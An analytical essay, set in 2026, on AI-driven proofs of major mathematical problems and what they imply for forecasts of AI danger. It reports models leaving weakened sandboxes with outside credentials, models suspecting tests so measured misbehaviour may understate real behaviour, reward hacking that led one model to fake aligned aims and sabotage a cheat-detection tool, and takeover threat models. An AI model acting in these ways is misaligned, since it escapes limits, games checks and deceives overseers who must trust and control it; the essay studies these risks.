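OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems as well as Navier–Stokes, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. On 6 October the company released hundreds more results, which OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* also credits to an internal model. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, counts 372 results, while Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, counts 722 manuscripts. OpenAI told reporters that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent (2026), *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). One result in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026)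 is that five colours are not enough to paint the plane so that points exactly one unit apart always differ in colour. Until then people had ruled out only four.

The most celebrated of the October results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns puzzles with many variables, each of which can take any of $k$ values. Each rule in a puzzle links two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If some assignment obeys every rule, a computer can easily find it by guessing one value and following the rules. The conjecture is that the puzzle becomes hard once a few rules have to fail. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is a $k$ for which it is NP-hard to tell puzzles where some assignment satisfies a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the rules from puzzles where none satisfies more than $\delta$. NP-hard means that no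 fast method exists unless P = NP, which hardly any experts believe.

The Unique Games Conjecture has many consequences. Suppose, for example, that someone wants to split the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. The standard method always gets at least about 87.8% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee more. Rumours of the AI proof had already led three computer scientists to rush out a milestone result of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026). Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson and has worked towards a proof for as long as he has known her, told him that the paper was unreadable without AI help. She also said that the proof introduces a completely new code, a "crazy recursive construction".

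On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof, produced by AI, that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists had long used it without such a proof. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November but complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work it rests on (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, November 2026). The proof solves half of another Millennium problem. The other half, proving that the theory has a "mass gap", was still open in late November.

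On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. If $P(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$, and $\mathrm{li}(x)$ is a standard formula that estimates it, the hypothesis is equivalent to

$$|P(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

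for every $x$ above 2,657. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that the formula misses the true number by no more than about 1.1 million.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's letter describing the work. Alpöge had seen how to combine two very different ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the full problem. The proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's argument for a simpler relative of the hypothesis. That argument uses zeros that count many times over, which have no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating them with a chain of about $\sqrt{X}$ transformations, called theta lifts, for a sum of length $X$. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

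The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers certified it within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof, including two that are formally proven never to accept a false proof.

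Outside mathematics the evidence is thinner. Anthropic said in September that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. That is about 20,000 agent-hours, or ten years of one person's work if an agent does as much in an hour as a person. In early October nobody yet knew what the system does. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought a more likely explanation was that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times (*Did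 Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, September 2026) that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them. If Mestre is right about the guidance, the search is weaker evidence of what AI does when left to itself.

### Who did the planning

Ngo's comparison of an AI scientist to a player with a human coach fits the Riemann proof fairly well. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Quanta Magazine contrasted Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with the single prompts behind most of OpenAI's October results. Alpöge chose the problem and the approach, and Claude then did things he would not have thought of.

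The single-prompt results involved much less coaching. But a person still picked the problem, which is an important part of research, so a model that spent a day on how to colour the plane did not have to decide which goal was worth pursuing.

But within a problem these systems plan a great deal. Getting through 17 million lines requires breaking the work into smaller results and keeping track of them. Ngo had also imagined an AI scientist that would be safe partly because it forgot what it was doing after a week or so. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, writes that people can now leave Claude unsupervised on their computers for weeks at a time. So forgetfulness is no longer a good explanation of why research AI has done so little harm. In this respect the systems of 2026 have become more like human scientists, who pursue long projects and mostly stay within them.

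### How the forecasts fared

Almost everyone underestimated the mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Skilled forecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would fall by the end of 2026. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date was in the 2040s as recently as July and about 2035 just before the announcement. (Someone also asked Claude for the chance of a proof within 40 days. It answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.)

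The Riemann hypothesis features in an old thought experiment about AI danger, in which people ask an AI to prove it and the AI turns the solar system into computing hardware to help it think. Bostrom discussed the thought experiment in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* tentatively traces it to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. The first AI to help prove the hypothesis did nothing like this. This shows that an AI can prove the hypothesis well before it is powerful enough to take whatever it likes, but it doesn't refute the thought experiment, which illustrates instrumental convergence in an agent that already has that power.

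Yudkowsky's statements from his debate with Ngo are a better test, because he said fairly precisely what he expected. In September 2021 he allowed that a shallow system might safely prove a very hard theorem. In the later conversation, he and Ngo agreed that mathematics was shallower than science, and he said he would be astonished if the far reaches of human mathematics turned out to be harder for AI than developing nanotechnology. These forecasts have held up so far, since AI has reached that level of mathematics and nobody has reported an AI that invents nanotechnology.

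This record also gives Yudkowsky's critics some support. The theorem-prover he thought might be safe would have learned mathematics by playing against itself. The systems that did the work in 2026 were language models that also write software and hold conversations, which makes them much closer to the general minds he feared. He was more worried about systems at Einstein's level, and on some mathematical problems these models are now well past it. So developers took a bigger risk than the one he thought might be acceptable, and so far it has gone better than he feared.

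In the later conversation, published in 2022, Yudkowsky said he was "pretty sure" that GPT-4 would not produce reasonable and correct science papers, and he was a little less sure about GPT-5. He was right about GPT-4. His forecast for GPT-5 is hard to judge because he had in mind the GPT-3 design with more layers and more training, and OpenAI has since added a lot of reinforcement learning.

Yudkowsky also called GPT-3's output on economics "remixed and regurgitated sentences". When Ngo imagined a model that could hold its own in an argument with a professor, Yudkowsky asked whether its points would be new or ones it had read somewhere. Language models have since passed that test, at least in mathematics. The construction Moshkovitz described was new, so the model could not have picked it up from an argument on the internet.

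Yudkowsky's most important forecast was that if an AI did write correct science papers, it had probably been through enough training to take it "beyond the point of safe shallowness". Mathematics hardly tests this, because he had already judged it safer. There is little else to test it with, since the enzyme system has no known function and Kapoor and colleagues found that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents produced. The forecast is also hard to refute, because a system past the safe point might have no chance to do damage, or might wait for a better chance. Several months without harm after the first excellent AI biology paper would count only slightly against it.

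Snider points out that Yudkowsky had said in advance that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be a dangerous threshold. When it came, Yudkowsky compared the news to a private company producing "a million tons of 15% enriched uranium", according to Mowshowitz. Bombs normally need uranium enriched to about 90%. Yudkowsky's concern is that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. He saw the proof as a warning about what comes next and did not claim that the system behind it was deadly.

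### Why a proof is an easy place to behave well

An AI doing mathematics has unusually little to gain from bad behaviour, especially when it has plenty of hardware and a decent chance of succeeding by honest work. A proof checker rejects false proofs, the laboratory supplies the computing power, and the model has no rivals for the equipment and no patients to harm.

An AI system might still cheat the program that checks its proofs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that as AI models became good at finding bugs, people worried that agents would exploit a flaw in Lean's core program instead of doing the proof they were given. Such flaws did exist, and researchers found a small spike of them in 2026. Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, has never seen an agent try to exploit one unless someone had asked it to. This is slightly better evidence than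 the proofs, because the agents sometimes could have cheated and apparently did not.

Claude also seems to invite others to check its work. Anthropic reports that in an earlier attempt on the hypothesis, Claude produced a partial result, offered to write it up as a paper, and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. A model trained to be helpful and modest would do this whatever its goals were, so the episode shows little more than that the training worked in that situation.

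Snider gives the Riemann proof more weight. He thinks people would have heard if Claude had decided to break into Harvard's mathematics department in search of someone else's solution, because the security procedures added after the Hugging Face break-in would have caught the attempt. His case for Claude's good character therefore rests partly on external restraint.

If Yudkowsky is right that AI will become very good at whatever people can test, it matters which parts of a takeover are testable. Breaking into a computer clearly is, because an attempt either works or fails, and a model can practise it millions of times. Winning people's trust, running an organisation and keeping a conspiracy quiet for two years take a long time and are hard to score. Current training methods would therefore produce systems that are much better at hacking than at ruling, which gives some protection for as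 long as that gap lasts.

### Behaviour in tests

Laboratories can also give an AI reasons to misbehave and watch what it does. In one test, Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the newer Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

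The 39% rate counts against the default claim, because a very capable model went outside its limits that often even though the company that trained it worries about such behavior. The drop to 3.1% supports the claim, because the newer model is more capable but goes outside its limits less often. If research ability and disregard for limits always grew together, the rate should have risen.

But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was in a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases a pre-release version considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model does what its developers intend when it has a chance not to.

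Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Let $m$ be the share of cases in which a model suspects a test, $a$ its rate of misbehaviour in those cases and $b$ its rate in the others. The rate that testers measure is

$$r = m\,a + (1-m)\,b.$$

With $r = 3.1\%$ and $m = 96\%$, the model could misbehave in 39% of the cases where it suspects nothing, which was Mythos 5's overall rate, if it also misbehaved in 1.6% of the rest. If it never misbehaved when it suspected a test, it could do so in 78% of the cases where it suspected nothing. Because $r$ and $m$ come from different tests, these calculations are illustrations, not estimates, and a model may suspect a test without behaving any differently. A model that is just as suspicious during ordinary work also has the same reason to behave well there, so testers would need to know how often Mythos 5.2 suspects a test when there isn't one.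 Anthropic itself says the suspicion makes the model's behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

A controlled experiment suggests that ordinary training can give AI something like the drives that evolution gave people, which would undermine the selection claim. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a language model documents about ways to fool the automatic tests that grade computer code. They then trained it by reinforcement on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training, where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to behave worse on tests that had nothing to do with cheating at code. It sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims or cooperated with people who had malicious aims. When the researchers asked it to work on a tool for catching such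 cheats, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time.

Standard safety training, which uses conversations, made this model behave well in conversations, but some of the misbehaviour remained in tasks where it acted as an agent. Instructions during training that said the tricks were acceptable worked much better. The model still learned the tricks, but the other misbehaviour largely failed to appear. One interpretation is that a model that cheats against its instructions learns to be the kind of character that cheats, while a model with permission learns only a technique. Text about people would already contain such characters. The researchers deliberately supplied the tricks, so the experiment shows that cheating can lead to other misbehaviour, but not how often it does in practice.

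In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim is correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

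### Separable, or not yet dangerous

METR's judgement is less reassuring than it would otherwise be because the models it considered date from July, and most of the discoveries in mathematics came afterwards. But mathematics may be a poor guide to the sort of capability METR had in mind. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index.

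In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. Judging what matters and throwing away a first attempt are close to what Yudkowsky meant by the deep parts of science. A system that is bad at both would probably also be bad at a long campaign for control, where no program checks each step.

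Snider leans toward reading all this as a sign that research ability is separable from danger. He writes that superhuman research luckily arrived before broad autonomy in the real world, which leaves time to use AI to help make AI safe. He admits that nobody planned this order, since the laboratories are training their models for autonomy too. A reader of his essay asked how research differs from real-world autonomy, apart from the lack of a robot body. It differs in that other people don't usually resist a proof, but an agent that works unsupervised for weeks already has a good deal of autonomy. Another reader thought a lasting solution to the safety problem might be far harder than the Riemann hypothesis, or might not exist, in which case an excellent AI mathematician would mostly help to build stronger AI.

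The other reading is that a dangerous level of capability exists, but no system has reached it. On this view, current AI is harmless for the same reason a bright twelve-year-old is no threat to the government. Williams raises a related possibility, that the intelligence needed for the hardest mathematics doesn't carry over far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and code, so models that can do such mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding.

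We can't use a year without a takeover to choose between these readings, because we would expect it under both. Suppose someone began 2026 by giving equal weight to three views, and thought a system that was already dangerous would have a 50% chance of doing nothing catastrophic by December, perhaps because it was waiting or because its developers had contained it. Bayes' rule then gives the following.

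| View | Weight at the start | Chance of a quiet year | Weight at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research ability is separable from danger | 1/3 | 100% | 40% |
| The dangerous level lies higher | 1/3 | 100% | 40% |
| AI that can do this research is already dangerous | 1/3 | 50% | 20% |

The year's events count against the view that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would already be out of control, but they don't help decide between the other two views.

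Other observations could distinguish between them. The separable view would be much stronger if models improved at open-ended work enough to meet Epoch's standard and still stayed within their limits when they had a real chance to exceed them and did not suspect a test. The fall from 39% to 3.1% would be early evidence of this if testers could show that suspicion did not cause it. If the rate instead rose again as models learned to handle long, messy projects, that would favour the view that danger begins at a higher level of capability. Developers might get little warning of that level, judging by the forecasters who in July still expected the Riemann proof in the 2040s.
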